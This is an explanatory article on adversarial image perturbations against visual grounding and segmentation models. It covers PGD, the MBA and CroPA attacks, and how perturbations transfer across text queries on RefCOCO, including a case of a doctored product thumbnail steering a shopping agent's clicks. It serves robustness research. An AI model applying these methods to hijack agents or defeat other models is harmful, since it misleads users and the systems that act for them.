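# Transfer of adversarial attacks across text queries in visual grounding models

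## What is visual grounding, and what does it mean for an attack to transfer across queries?

Visual grounding is the task of finding the part of an image that a piece of text describes. A grounding model takes an image and a text query and marks a location, for example by drawing a box around a cup or clicking a button. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) lists robot control, question answering about images and agents that operate websites among the uses of visual grounding. An adversarial attack on a grounding model is a small, calculated change to the image, meant to be too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model mark the wrong thing or nothing. Attackers often calculate the change using one or a few particular queries, but the user may type a different one. If the altered image still fools the model, the attack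 has transferred across queries.

### From a query to a place in the image

A photograph might show a desk with a laptop in the middle, a red cup to its left and a white cup to its right. The queries "the cup left of the laptop" and "the red cup" have the same correct answer. "The white cup" and "the laptop" refer to other objects in the photograph.

A grounding model outputs a bounding box around the object in referring expression comprehension, and a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object, in referring expression segmentation. Both tasks assume that the query fits exactly one object. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit point out that real queries often break this assumption, and newer "generalised" versions allow several objects or none. SAM3, a segmentation model from 2025, takes a short noun phrase and masks every instance of it, so "cup" should yield two masks in an image with two cups.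 According to *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026), SAM3 multiplies each candidate's score by the probability that the concept is present anywhere in the image, and drops candidates whose product falls below a threshold. Lowering that shared probability can therefore remove both cups at once.

The usual score for a box or a mask is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the answer and the correct region share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the red cup's true box runs from pixel (100, 100) to (200, 200) and the model returns (120, 110) to (220, 210). The overlap is 80 by 90 pixels, or 7,200. Each box has 10,000 pixels, so together they cover 20,000 − 7,200 = 12,800, and the IoU is 0.56. This box passes under the common rule, which accepts an IoU above 0.5. If it were ten pixels further right, the overlap would shrink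 to 6,300 and the IoU to 0.46, which is a miss. An attack on boxes can therefore succeed by shifting the box so little that a user would hardly mind.

A click can shift further than a box and still count as correct. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026), which studies models that operate screens, accepts a click anywhere inside the true box of the intended button or field. If a model outputs a box, *MissClick* uses its centre as the click. The box that just failed would pass under this rule, because its centre at (180, 160) is well inside the cup's true box. Many of these models write coordinates as digits, like any other text. On the paper's scale of 0 to 1,000, changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click by a tenth of the screen, while changing the last digit by one moves it by a thousandth.

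### Changing the image within a budget

A colour photograph typically stores three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255. The perturbation δ is a list of amounts to add to those numbers, and the budget ε limits the size of each amount. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Each change is small, but the attacker can set all 921,600 values in a 640 by 480 photograph separately.

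The standard way to choose the amounts is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied on image classifiers. The attacker defines a loss, a number for how far the model's output is from the output the attacker wants, and computes its gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. One step moves every value by the same small amount α in the helpful direction, and a projection Π clips back whatever has left the budget:

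x_next = Π( x_now − α · sign(∇L) )

*MBA* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an attack on segmentation models, uses a step of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. If a pixel value started at 120, is now 135, and raising it lowers the loss, the step takes it to 137 and clipping returns it to 136, the highest value the budget allows. An attack typically runs for a hundred steps. An attacker who only wants to drive the model away from the correct answer measures the loss against that answer instead and changes the minus sign in the step to a plus.

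Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is a good reason to trust PGD on the input it optimises. But their classifiers took no text query, so the result doesn't show how well a perturbation works when the query changes.

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute its gradients. An attack with access to the weights is called white-box. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks them and must either send trial inputs to the model or compute the perturbation on a different one. Some attacks need only part of the model. In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (2025), the untargeted attacks need only the visual encoder, which turns the screenshot into features, while the targeted attacks need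 the whole model. Access to the model is separate from knowledge of the query. Ran and Zhao assume the attacker has both. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the model but does not know what the user will type, which is the combination that matters most for transfer across queries.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want suppression, where the correct answer disappears or goes wrong in any way, while others want steering, where the answer moves to a place they choose. The usual terms, untargeted and targeted, don't match this distinction exactly. Chen and colleagues call their attack targeted because it aims at one specific mask, but that mask is empty, so the attack is a form of suppression. *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of steering boxes. One sends every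 query to the same fixed box, such as the top left corner. The other rotates the boxes among the objects, so that a query for the red cup gets the laptop's box and a query for the laptop gets the white cup's. Rotation works only if the model continues to distinguish between queries, whereas a model that had stopped responding to the query could still meet the fixed-box goal.

All of these attacks leave the query unchanged. In *Words Aren't Enough, Their Order Matters* (2020), Akula, Gella and colleagues instead kept the image the same and had people rewrite the query, for example from "pastry on the plate next to a blue fork" to "a blue fork next to the pastry plate".

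### The same image, another query

An attacker rarely knows the user's words. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a seller who controls one product thumbnail on a shopping site and wants a customer's AI agent to click it. The seller may know the site's layout and what customers typically want, but not what a given customer will request. Someone who posts a private photograph and wants to stop models from picking things out of it also doesn't know what the queries will be. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced transfer across queries under the name cross-prompt adversarial transferability, gives both motives, and Chen and colleagues repeat them for segmentation. The photograph's owner needs the attack to work more consistently than the seller does, because a single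 query that gets through may be enough to defeat the protection, while the seller profits from every customer whose request happens to work.

The definition is short. Let f be the model, x the clean image, and δ a perturbation that the attacker has computed with some set of proxy texts, queries that stand in for the unknown ones. Let H be a set of held-out queries, none of them among the proxy texts, and let s be 1 when the attack meets its stated goal and 0 when it doesn't. Then

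transfer rate = (1/|H|) · Σ s( f(x + δ, q) ), with the sum over all q in H.

The attacker cannot change the perturbation after seeing q. For example, a perturbation might be computed with "the cup left of the laptop" and tested on the other three desk queries. If the mask vanishes for "the red cup" but survives for "the white cup" and "the laptop", the transfer rate is one third. That figure doesn't show that the attack worked on the only rewording of the original query and failed on both queries for other objects.

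The result of the formula depends on how s is defined. Luo and colleagues, whose models answer in text, count a targeted attack as successful only if the model outputs exactly the chosen word, by default "unknown". Chen and colleagues count a success when the returned mask has fewer pixels than a set share of the true mask, 30% in their main results. Success rates under these two goals are not directly comparable. The rate on the unaltered image also matters, because a model's ordinary mistakes can meet the attack's goal. Gao and colleagues found that MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model that outputs boxes, met their rotation goal on 8.89% of queries with clean images, compared with 0.13% for the fixed corner box.

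### Five changes that go by the name of transfer

Researchers use "transfer", "cross-text" and "cross-prompt" for changes that differ a good deal in difficulty. For a perturbation computed with "the cup left of the laptop", they come apart like this:

| What changes | Example | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| The wording, for the same object | "the red cup" | cross-text |
| The object, in the same image | "the laptop" | cross-text, cross-prompt |
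| The type of prompt | a point or a box placed on the red cup | cross-prompt |
| The image | the same perturbation added to a street scene | universal, cross-domain |
| The model | the altered desk photograph given to another model | cross-model, black-box transfer |

*MBA* tests whether an attack transfers to rewordings of a query. For each object in an image, Chen and colleagues pick one referring expression at random as proxy text and keep the rest for the test. If they applied the split as they describe it, every held-out query names an object that the perturbation already targeted under another description. A query for an object that the perturbation did not target is probably harder to attack, since the model can use different pixels and different words to answer it, so results on rewordings don't establish transfer to such queries.

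"Cross-prompt" has had a narrower meaning in work on SAM, the Segment Anything Model, which in its original form takes points and boxes. *Attack-SAM* (2023) used the term for transfer from one clicked point to another. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (2023) kept that meaning, computing perturbations on between 1 and 100 points and testing them on 64 random ones. In *DarkSAM* (2024), the term covers transfer between points and boxes in both directions, and perturbations built with boxes generally transferred better than those built with points. *Robust SAM* (2025) also uses the term for points and boxes. None of this work involves text, and success with points is weak evidence of success with text. When Chen and colleagues adapted two point-based attacks to EVF-SAM and EVF-SAM2, which add text queries to the SAM family, each attack suppressed the mask for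 fewer than 6% of held-out expressions on every dataset.

A universal perturbation is meant to work on any image. Wang and colleagues compute one for SAM3 from 100 images with up to four noun phrases each, then test it on other images, so both the image and its query are new. The shopping thumbnail in Han and colleagues' work falls between a fixed image and a new one because its altered pixels stay the same, but the products around it and its place on the page change between visits.

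Transfer to another model has been studied the longest, and it is what "transferability" means without further qualification. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a plain iterated gradient attack fooled the classifier it was computed on 99.6% of the time, but fooled seven other standard classifiers only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. Changing several things at once can reduce success further. Luo and colleagues report success near zero when they varied the prompt and image together, and also when they moved to a model with a very different architecture. Between the related models BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, about 10% of attacks still worked. These attacks had to force one exact word, which is demanding, so Luo and colleagues' results don't rule out that suppression survives the same changes.

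### RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg

Most tests of transfer across queries use RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, because these datasets include several human descriptions of the same object. All three use photographs from MS-COCO, a large collection with outlined objects. The collectors chose images with at least two objects of the same kind, so "giraffe" alone would usually be ambiguous. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) describes the game used to collect RefCOCO, in which one player described an outlined object and a second player had to click on it from the description alone. RefCOCO+ used the same game but banned location words. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, built RefCOCOg without a game by having one paid worker write a description at leisure and another check it by clicking on the object.

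The same giraffe is "giraffe on left" in RefCOCO, "giraffe with lowered head" in RefCOCO+ and "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" in RefCOCOg. Expressions average 3.61 words in RefCOCO, 3.53 in RefCOCO+ and 8.43 in RefCOCOg. When a perturbation transfers to a new query in RefCOCO, that query often differs by little more than a position word, while in RefCOCO+ the new query has to rely on another feature of the object's appearance.

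RefCOCO holds 142,209 expressions for 50,000 objects in 19,994 images, or about 2.8 expressions per object, and RefCOCO+ is almost the same size. (Chen and colleagues mistakenly give 50,000 as the number of images.) Mao and colleagues report 1.91 expressions per object for RefCOCOg. If one expression per object is used as the proxy text, fewer than two rewordings remain for the average RefCOCO object, and about one for RefCOCOg. These averages are hard to reconcile with the *MBA* experiments, where Chen and colleagues report roughly four test expressions for every proxy text. Perhaps their 750 images per dataset had unusually many expressions per object, or perhaps they used fewer than one proxy text per object. In the second case, some held-out queries would concern objects that no proxy text named, so the test would mix rewordings with new objects.

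The labels are also noisy. In *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) manually checked the validation and test sets and found errors in 14% of the annotations in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+ and 5% in RefCOCOg, including misdrawn boxes and descriptions that fit a different object. Because of these errors, a correct prediction can be marked wrong, and an untargeted attack can then be counted as causing a failure it did not cause, unless the experimenters first discard the queries for which the model is marked wrong on the clean image.

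Even when the label is correct, a model may not need to understand the sentence to find the object. When Akula and colleagues shuffled the words of RefCOCOg test expressions, people could still find the object for 83.7% of them, so a few content words are enough for most queries. Two descriptions of one object will often share some of those words, especially the object's name, such as "giraffe". A held-out expression can therefore be a new sentence and still overlap heavily with the proxy text.

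## Does a perturbation made for one referring expression work on others?

A perturbation made for one referring expression sometimes works on others, and perturbations computed with several expressions do so more often. On RefCOCO, Chen and colleagues found that perturbations computed with a single expression suppressed the mask for 16% to 43% of held-out expressions, depending on the model. With several expressions per image, the range was 26% to 82%. The additional expressions described other objects in the image, so the attack may have succeeded more often because it covered more of the objects that the test queries described, rather than because it worked better on new wordings.

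### Results on three segmentation models

Chen and colleagues attacked EVF-SAM, EVF-SAM2 and DMMI, a 2023 segmentation model that is not built on SAM. They drew 750 random images from each of the three RefCOCO datasets, used one expression per object as proxy text and held out the rest, about four per proxy text. They report evaluating more than 50,000 expressions in total. At RefCOCO's average of seven expressions per image, 2,250 images would have only about 16,000, so the total probably counts each expression once per model.

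The attack uses white-box PGD with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255, and aims to make the model output an empty mask. The single-text version computes the loss from one proxy text, while the multi-text version sums the losses over all of an image's proxy texts at each step. Chen and colleagues report ten iterations per image, which is enough for a pixel value to reach the limit of the budget. But they also tried updating one part of their method only every 15 or 20 iterations, which would make little sense in a run of ten, so the actual number of iterations is uncertain.

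EVF-SAM and EVF-SAM2 give every pixel a score, positive for the object and negative for the background. For these models, the loss is the square of the amount by which a score exceeds −10. A pixel with a score of 4 contributes 14² = 196, one with a score of −3 still contributes 49, and one below −10 contributes nothing. The attack therefore keeps lowering a pixel's score after the pixel has left the mask. This should help transfer, because a new query then has to raise the score by several points to return the pixel to the mask. For DMMI, the loss is the weighted cross-entropy from the model's original training, with every pixel labelled as background.

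The main measure is the attack success rate at the 30% threshold, or ASR@30: the share of held-out expressions for which the returned mask has less than 30% as many pixels as the true one. If the red cup on the desk covers 4,000 pixels, the attack succeeds when the model returns fewer than 1,200. Only the size of the mask counts, so a large mask on the wrong object is a failure for the attack. In the September 2025 version of the paper, the rates in percent were:

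| Model | Dataset | Attack-SAM (points) | SRA (points) | Single-text | Multi-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVF-SAM | RefCOCO | 5.4 | 6.0 | 36.6 | 81.7 |
| EVF-SAM | RefCOCO+ | 1.1 | 1.2 | 18.4 | 75.3 |
| EVF-SAM | RefCOCOg | 1.7 | 1.6 | 19.1 | 77.0 |
| EVF-SAM2 | RefCOCO | 0.8 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 26.4 |
| EVF-SAM2 | RefCOCO+ | 1.6 | 1.0 | 10.3 | 25.0 |
| EVF-SAM2 | RefCOCOg | 2.1 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
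| DMMI | RefCOCO | – | – | 43.1 | 66.0 |
| DMMI | RefCOCO+ | – | – | 35.0 | 64.0 |
| DMMI | RefCOCOg | – | – | 27.0 | 57.1 |

The multi-text attack succeeds more often than the single-text attack in every row, but the margin varies widely. It succeeds four times as often on EVF-SAM with RefCOCO+, but only one and a half times as often on DMMI with RefCOCO. Chen and colleagues' own method, which also perturbs the text while computing the adversarial image, has success rates 2 to 9 percentage points higher than the multi-text attack.

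Single-text perturbations also damage many masks without removing them. On RefCOCO, the average IoU between EVF-SAM's mask and the true one was 77% under Attack-SAM, 40% under the single-text attack and 11% under the multi-text attack. The effect is stronger on DMMI. With RefCOCO+, the single-text attack shrank only 35% of the masks below the threshold, yet the average IoU over all held-out expressions was 16.6%. The masks that stayed above the threshold can't have averaged much more than 25%, so many of them were largely in the wrong place. An attacker who only wants wrong masks would count many of these as successes.

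Attack-SAM and the Sampling-based Region Attack (SRA) almost never worked on text queries. Attack-SAM computes its perturbation for a particular point or box. SRA samples a grid of points across the target region so that the perturbation will work wherever the user clicks, but this made no real difference when the query was text. Both attacks need SAM's point input, so Chen and colleagues could not run them on DMMI. They attribute the poor results on text queries to the absence of language from the optimisation. An attack can work across prompt types, however. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) describes an attack on SAM-family models that lowers segmentation quality under text, point and box prompts, most of all under text.

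The failed attacks also provide a rough baseline for the models' ordinary mistakes, which could in principle account for some of the successes. Chen and colleagues give no ASR@30 for unaltered images, but an image with an ineffective perturbation is close to an unaltered one, and ASR@30 on those images was at most 6% and usually below 2%. The single-text attack therefore caused most of the failures attributed to it on EVF-SAM and EVF-SAM2. There is no such check for DMMI.

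### New wordings or new objects?

Suppose annotators had described all three objects in the desk photograph. The multi-text attack would use one expression for the red cup, one for the white cup and one for the laptop. The single-text attack might use only "the cup left of the laptop". As far as the description of the experiment shows, both attacks are then tested on the same held-out expressions. For both attacks, "the red cup" rewords an expression used in the optimisation. "The open computer" does so only for the multi-text attack, because the single-text attack used no expression for the laptop.

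RefCOCO has about 2.5 objects per image, so one expression covers about 40% of them. If the single-text attack did as well as the multi-text attack on the object it covers and never succeeded on any other, its overall success rate should be roughly 40% of the multi-text rate. The same estimate applies to RefCOCO+, which is almost the same size.

| Model | Dataset | Single-text rate if only coverage mattered | Single-text rate found |
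|---|---|---|---|
| EVF-SAM | RefCOCO | 32.7 | 36.6 |
| EVF-SAM | RefCOCO+ | 30.1 | 18.4 |
| EVF-SAM2 | RefCOCO | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| EVF-SAM2 | RefCOCO+ | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| DMMI | RefCOCO | 26.4 | 43.1 |
| DMMI | RefCOCO+ | 25.6 | 35.0 |

For EVF-SAM on RefCOCO, the gap between the two attacks (36.6% against 81.7%) is about what coverage alone would produce, and the same is true for EVF-SAM2 on RefCOCO+. These results therefore don't show that the multi-text attack works any better on a new description of an object it has already targeted.

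The EVF-SAM result on RefCOCO+ doesn't fit this explanation. Even if every single-text success there concerned the covered object, the success rate for that object would be 18.4 / 0.4 = 46%, far below the multi-text average of 75%. Including expressions for the other objects apparently made the perturbation work better on rewordings of the first object's expression. One would expect this if a perturbation computed with a single sentence depends partly on incidental details of that sentence's wording.

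The attack's success rate on DMMI is instead higher than calculated. On RefCOCO, the single-text attack succeeded on 43% of held-out expressions, but only about 40% of them should refer to the covered object, so at least a few successes must have involved other objects. If the attack matched the multi-text rate on the covered object, it also succeeded on about 28% of the expressions for other objects, minus those DMMI gets wrong on clean images. This would be real transfer to new objects, and it is the best sign of such transfer in the study.

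This calculation assumes that the 750 images resemble the full dataset, which the high ratio of held-out expressions to proxy texts puts in doubt. If there were 1.5 objects per image instead of 2.5, coverage alone would predict a single-text rate of 54% for EVF-SAM on RefCOCO, and the 36.6% would look like a failure on rewordings. So the calculation can't settle the question, but it does show that the gap between the two attacks doesn't measure how much varied wording helps.

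To separate the effect of more wordings from the effect of more objects, an experimenter would keep the number of proxy texts constant. One attack would use three wordings for one object, and another would use one wording for each of three objects. The test would score new wordings for those objects separately from expressions for objects not used in the attack. Chen and colleagues pool all held-out expressions into one rate. RefCOCO has only 2.8 expressions per object, too few for this test, so an experimenter would have to write more. Results on SAM3 leave the same ambiguity. When Wang and colleagues went from one noun phrase per training image to four, SAM3's score under attack fell from 46.00 to 18.73, but the extra phrases added concepts as well as text.

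### Why a step against one query can miss another

Partial transfer already appears in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose an image consists of three values, and a query's score is a weighted sum of them. Query A has the weights (2, 1, −1) and query B has (2, −1, 1). The object stays in the mask while the score is above zero, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The best step against A lowers the first two values by ε and raises the third:

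change in A = 2(−ε) + 1(−ε) − 1(+ε) = −4ε

change in B = 2(−ε) − 1(−ε) + 1(+ε) = 0

Both queries depend heavily on the first value, and the step lowers it. For B, though, the changes to the other two values exactly cancel the effect of lowering the first. A step against both queries starts from the sum of their weights, (4, 0, 0), so it lowers only the first value, and each score falls by 2ε.

Attacking both queries halves the effect on A. If both scores start at 3 and ε is 1, the step against A lowers A to −1 and leaves B at 3, while the step against the sum lowers both to 1, which suppresses neither. With ε = 2, the step against the sum lowers both to −1, while the step against A still does nothing to B. An attack on several queries may therefore need a larger budget before its advantage appears.

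Chen and colleagues' results at four perturbation budgets broadly agree with this. At 4/255, neither attack transferred to any useful extent, with the single-text attack succeeding on 6.0% of held-out expressions and the multi-text attack on 9.1%. The rates were 15.2% and 27.6% at 8/255, 23.4% and 44.9% at 12/255, and 26.0% and 57.1% at 16/255. The multi-text rate was therefore about one and a half times the single-text rate at the smallest budget and more than twice at the largest. Chen and colleagues don't name the model or dataset for this experiment, but the rates at 16/255 nearly match those for DMMI on RefCOCOg.

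A perturbation computed against two queries may not work on a third. The step against the sum leaves the score of a held-out query C with weights (0, 1, 2) unchanged, because it changes only the first value, which C doesn't depend on. The step against A raises C's score by ε. The multi-text attack transfers to a new query only to the extent that the query depends on the same image features as the proxy texts.

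The arithmetic is the same whether B rewords A or names a different object. A rewording presumably has weights closer to A's, since both queries depend on evidence for the same object in the same place. In a real network, the gradients of each query's loss play the role of the weights, and they change with the image and with every step. Chen and colleagues don't report how similar these gradients are across queries, so nobody can yet check the explanation directly on their models.

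### Where the text enters the model

EVF-SAM processes the image twice. As Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EVF-SAM*, describe the design, SAM's original image encoder turns the picture into features without using the text. A separate multimodal encoder, called BEIT-3, receives the text together with a copy of the picture shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and lets words and image patches influence each other from its first layers. Its output is a single summary vector, which takes the place of the point or box that a user of the original SAM would supply. The mask decoder then combines this vector with the features from SAM's encoder. *AffordanceSAM* (2025), which builds on EVF-SAM, sets out the same steps in formulas that can be condensed to

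mask = D( E(x), P( c(x, q) ) )

where E is SAM's image encoder, c is the summary vector, P is the prompt encoder and D is the mask decoder. The image x appears twice, once alone and once with the query q. Damage to E(x) is present whatever the user types. Damage to c(x, q) has to arise again for every query.

Much of the information about which zebra is at the top left apparently reaches the decoder through BEIT-3's summary vector, which depends on the query. When Zhang and colleagues gave BEIT-3 only the text, so that the vector contained nothing from the image, the overlap with the true masks on one of RefCOCO's test sets was 65.1%, compared with 83.7% when BEIT-3 also received the image. An attack can therefore remove the mask for "zebra top left" by corrupting that vector while leaving SAM's own features mostly intact, and another query could then still find the zebra. A loss that contains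 only one query does not favour damage that all queries share. Adding more queries changes this, because their gradients reinforce each other where they agree and partly cancel where they don't.

The point-based attacks test how well a perturbation transfers through shared image features. They use a click instead of text, which bypasses BEIT-3, so the gradient can reach the pixels only through SAM's image encoder. EVF-SAM uses that same encoder, with its weights frozen, for every text query. If the attacks had destroyed the object's features, text queries should have failed too, but EVF-SAM kept an average IoU of about 77% on RefCOCO under Attack-SAM. The altered features must still have contained enough information for the decoder to draw the mask when the prompt came from BEIT-3. Two queries can therefore use the same image encoder without both being vulnerable to the same attack.

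DMMI brings the text in much earlier. Its visual encoder has four stages (Hu, Wang and colleagues, *Beyond One-to-One*, 2023). After each stage, an attention module mixes the words into the image features and passes them on, and the decoder uses the text again. Only the first stage computes the same features whether the query is "the red cup" or "the laptop".

Single-text perturbations do better on DMMI than on EVF-SAM on all three datasets, for example 35.0% against 18.4% on RefCOCO+. If the amount of shared processing decided how well attacks transfer, they should do worse on DMMI. Damage in DMMI's first stage may spread through the later stages, or DMMI may be easier to attack. The loss functions also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared processing. The point at which text enters the model can explain why transfer is incomplete, but it doesn't predict which model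 will show more transfer.

EVF-SAM2 is the hardest of the three to attack, and the multi-text attack gains little there. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SAM2's memory mechanism, which strengthens predictions with features from earlier images and prompts. That explanation is doubtful because the experiments use single photographs, with no earlier video frames to draw on. A simpler possibility is that the attack often fails on EVF-SAM2 even for its own proxy texts, perhaps because ten iterations are too few. Chen and colleagues report success rates only for held-out expressions, so this can't be checked. The 26% on RefCOCO would indicate poor transfer if the multi-text attack suppressed 95% of its proxy texts on EVF-SAM2, but weak optimisation and nearly complete transfer if it suppressed only 30%.

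## Does perturbing the text during optimisation help an attack reach unseen queries?

Perturbing the text during optimisation usually helps an attack reach unseen queries, but the gain on grounding models is modest. A query such as "the red cup" enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker with the model's weights can alter those numbers just as they alter pixels. The attacker adjusts the image perturbation to make the mask disappear and adjusts the embedding to bring it back, so the perturbation has to work against a harder text than the original query. The attacker then discards the altered embedding and keeps only the image.

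Luo and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA) for models that answer in text. Chen and colleagues adapted it to segmentation. On RefCOCO, the adapted version raised the success rate of the multi-text attack from 81.7% to 84.1% on EVF-SAM, from 26.4% to 34.6% on EVF-SAM2 and from 66.0% to 71.0% on DMMI.

### How the algorithm works

Let e be the embedding of a proxy text, δ the image perturbation and η the text perturbation. The loss L is low when the attack succeeds. The attacker looks for

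min over δ of [ max over η of L( f(x + δ, e + η) ) ], with |δ| ≤ ε_v and |η| ≤ ε_t

The image budget ε_v and the text budget ε_t limit how much each individual number can change. Chen and colleagues set ε_v to 16/255 and ε_t to 0.2, but these values are not on the same scale. The severity of a 0.2 change depends on the usual size of the numbers in the embedding, which they don't report.

Solving the inner maximisation completely at every step would be slow, so the two perturbations take turns. In the segmentation version, the attacker:

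1. turns every proxy text into an embedding and starts from the clean image;
2. adds up the loss over all proxy texts, using the embeddings as they currently stand, and moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the total;
3. on every Nth step, also moves every number in each embedding by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips it to within 0.2 of its original value;
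4. clips the image to its own budget and returns to step 2 until the run ends;
5. keeps the image and discards the embeddings.

The update interval N is 10 by default, so the text updates add only about a tenth to the computation. CroPA differs by drawing one proxy prompt at random at each step instead of summing the loss over all of them. Its pseudocode also clips only the image, so only the number and size of the steps limit how far the text can move. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme with the roles swapped, training a piece of text on worst-case images so that it misleads a model across many images.

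### What the text step does in a simple model

Suppose a model's score for an object is x·Mt, where x holds the pixel values, t is the text embedding and M is a table of weights. The attacker wants a low score. For a given image, the worst text perturbation within the budget gives

max over |η| ≤ ε_t of x·M(t + η) = x·Mt + ε_t · Σ |(Mᵀx)_j|, with the sum over all j

The score multiplies the jth entry of the embedding by (Mᵀx)_j. The worst perturbation shifts each entry by ε_t in the direction of its multiplier's sign, which raises the score by ε_t times the multiplier's absolute value. The total increase is ε_t times the L1 norm of Mᵀx, which measures how strongly the score depends on the text. The image perturbation therefore has to lower both the proxy text's score and the model's sensitivity to the text.

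The three-value image from the previous section shows what this can achieve. Query A had the weights (2, 1, −1) and query B had (2, −1, 1). Both fit a single formula with one text number t, which is 1 for A and −1 for B:

score = 2x₁ + t(x₂ − x₃)

The first term doesn't depend on the text, so the penalty leaves it alone. An attack that uses only A, but perturbs the text, minimises

2x₁ + (x₂ − x₃) + ε_t |x₂ − x₃|

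Let both scores start at 3, with x₂ equal to x₃. Pushing x₂ − x₃ one unit below zero lowers A's score by 1 and adds a penalty of ε_t, the text budget. If ε_t is below 1, the reduction outweighs the penalty, so the attack makes the same changes as the plain attack on A and fails on B. If ε_t is above 1, the attack lowers only x₁. With an image budget of 2, both scores then fall from 3 to −1, so the attack also succeeds on B, which it never used. An attack on A and B together would have made the same change.

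The text number for B is 2 away from the one for A, yet a text budget only just above 1 was enough. The text perturbation only has to be large enough that damage which depends on the text no longer helps the attack, even if it falls short of the new query. The drawback is that with an image budget of 1, both scores end at 1 and neither object disappears, whereas the plain attack would have suppressed A.

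None of this guarantees transfer in a real network. The calculation covers embeddings within the budget, which need not correspond to any sentence. When Luo and colleagues looked up the nearest word to each perturbed token embedding, they always got the original word back. The perturbation can't add or remove words either, since it only shifts the embeddings of existing tokens. They saw this as a strength, because the attack covers embeddings that no readable prompt can reach. But users type readable text, so if the method transfers to their queries, the likelier reason is a weaker dependence on the text, as in the small model, rather than exposure to similar queries during optimisation.

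Luo and colleagues also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, and the perturbed prompts covered a wider area than a larger set of real prompts did. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances or areas.

### CroPA on questions, labels and captions

Luo and colleagues tested CroPA on BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and an open version of Flamingo, another vision-language model. The prompts asked for captions, for one-word labels, or for answers to questions, some general ("Are there bridges in the image?") and some specific to the image. The target answer was again "unknown". They varied the number of prompts used in the optimisation from 1 to 100, with these success rates in percent, averaged over the tasks:

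| Prompts used | Flamingo, plain attack | Flamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, plain attack | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 44 | 34 | 60 |
| 5 | 56 | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| 10 | 62 | 74 | 71 | 86 |
| 50 | 57 | 75 | 70 | 90 |
| 100 | 60 | 77 | 69 | 92 |

Using more than about ten prompts doesn't improve the plain attack. CroPA with ten prompts does better than the plain attack with a hundred on both models, which is the best evidence that perturbing the text achieves something that more prompts don't. But the plain attack may level off partly because the runs are too short. Each step uses a single prompt, so in a run of fixed length, each prompt gets a tenth as many steps when there are a hundred prompts as when there are ten. Even with ten prompts, the plain attack was still improving after 1,000 steps. CroPA passed 60% after about 500 steps, while the plain attack needed more than 1,000.

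The gains differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Flamingo with ten prompts, CroPA raised success on general questions from 67% to 92%, but only from 64% to 70% on labels and from 31% to 34% on captions. When Luo and colleagues halved the image budget to 8/255, CroPA still beat the plain attack on questions but did worse on labels (48% against 56%) and captions (3% against 6%). The small model has the same weakness, because making an image less sensitive to the text takes up budget that the plain attack uses to improve the score.

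CroPA's advantage grew with the number of prompts when the attack only had to change the answer in any way, an easier goal that is closer to suppressing a mask. The advantage was slight with one prompt (63% against 61%) and larger with ten (74% against 66%) and a hundred (81% against 68%).

In a variant that updates the text at every iteration, a text step size of 0.01 was too large for the optimisation to converge. A step size of 0.001 gave the best transfer, but not the lowest final loss. About 500 iterations into that run, the loss rose slightly while success on new prompts rose a great deal. This suggests that the method does not improve transfer merely by optimising better against its own prompts. The version that updates the text less often did slightly better still, at 74% against 71% on Flamingo.

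### The reproduction and a rival method

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the main results. On Flamingo with ten prompts and the target "unknown", they measured 61% for the plain attack and 77% for CroPA, close to the original 62% and 74%. CroPA also had the higher average for the other five target phrases. Because they used the original code and seeds, their results show that the published numbers can be reproduced, but they are weaker evidence than matching results from an independent implementation would be.

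Some of the original findings replicated less well. Success rose with the number of steps on average, but was unstable within individual tasks. The results differed most when the model received two example images before the attacked one. Luo and colleagues had reported that CroPA's success on captions fell from 34% to 26% in this test, whereas Mittal and colleagues saw it fall from 42% to 3%. An attack that transfers across prompts can therefore still fail when another part of the input changes.

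The reproduction also gives settings that the original description leaves out. The attack updates the text only ten times, once every 30 steps during the first 300 of 1,701 steps. With the listed step size of 0.01, no number in an embedding can move more than 0.1 from its original value, so the stated limit of 0.27 would never be reached. For the remaining 1,400 steps, the attack optimises the image against a fixed set of slightly shifted texts. CroPA may therefore work more like training on altered copies of the prompts than like optimising the image and text against each other throughout.

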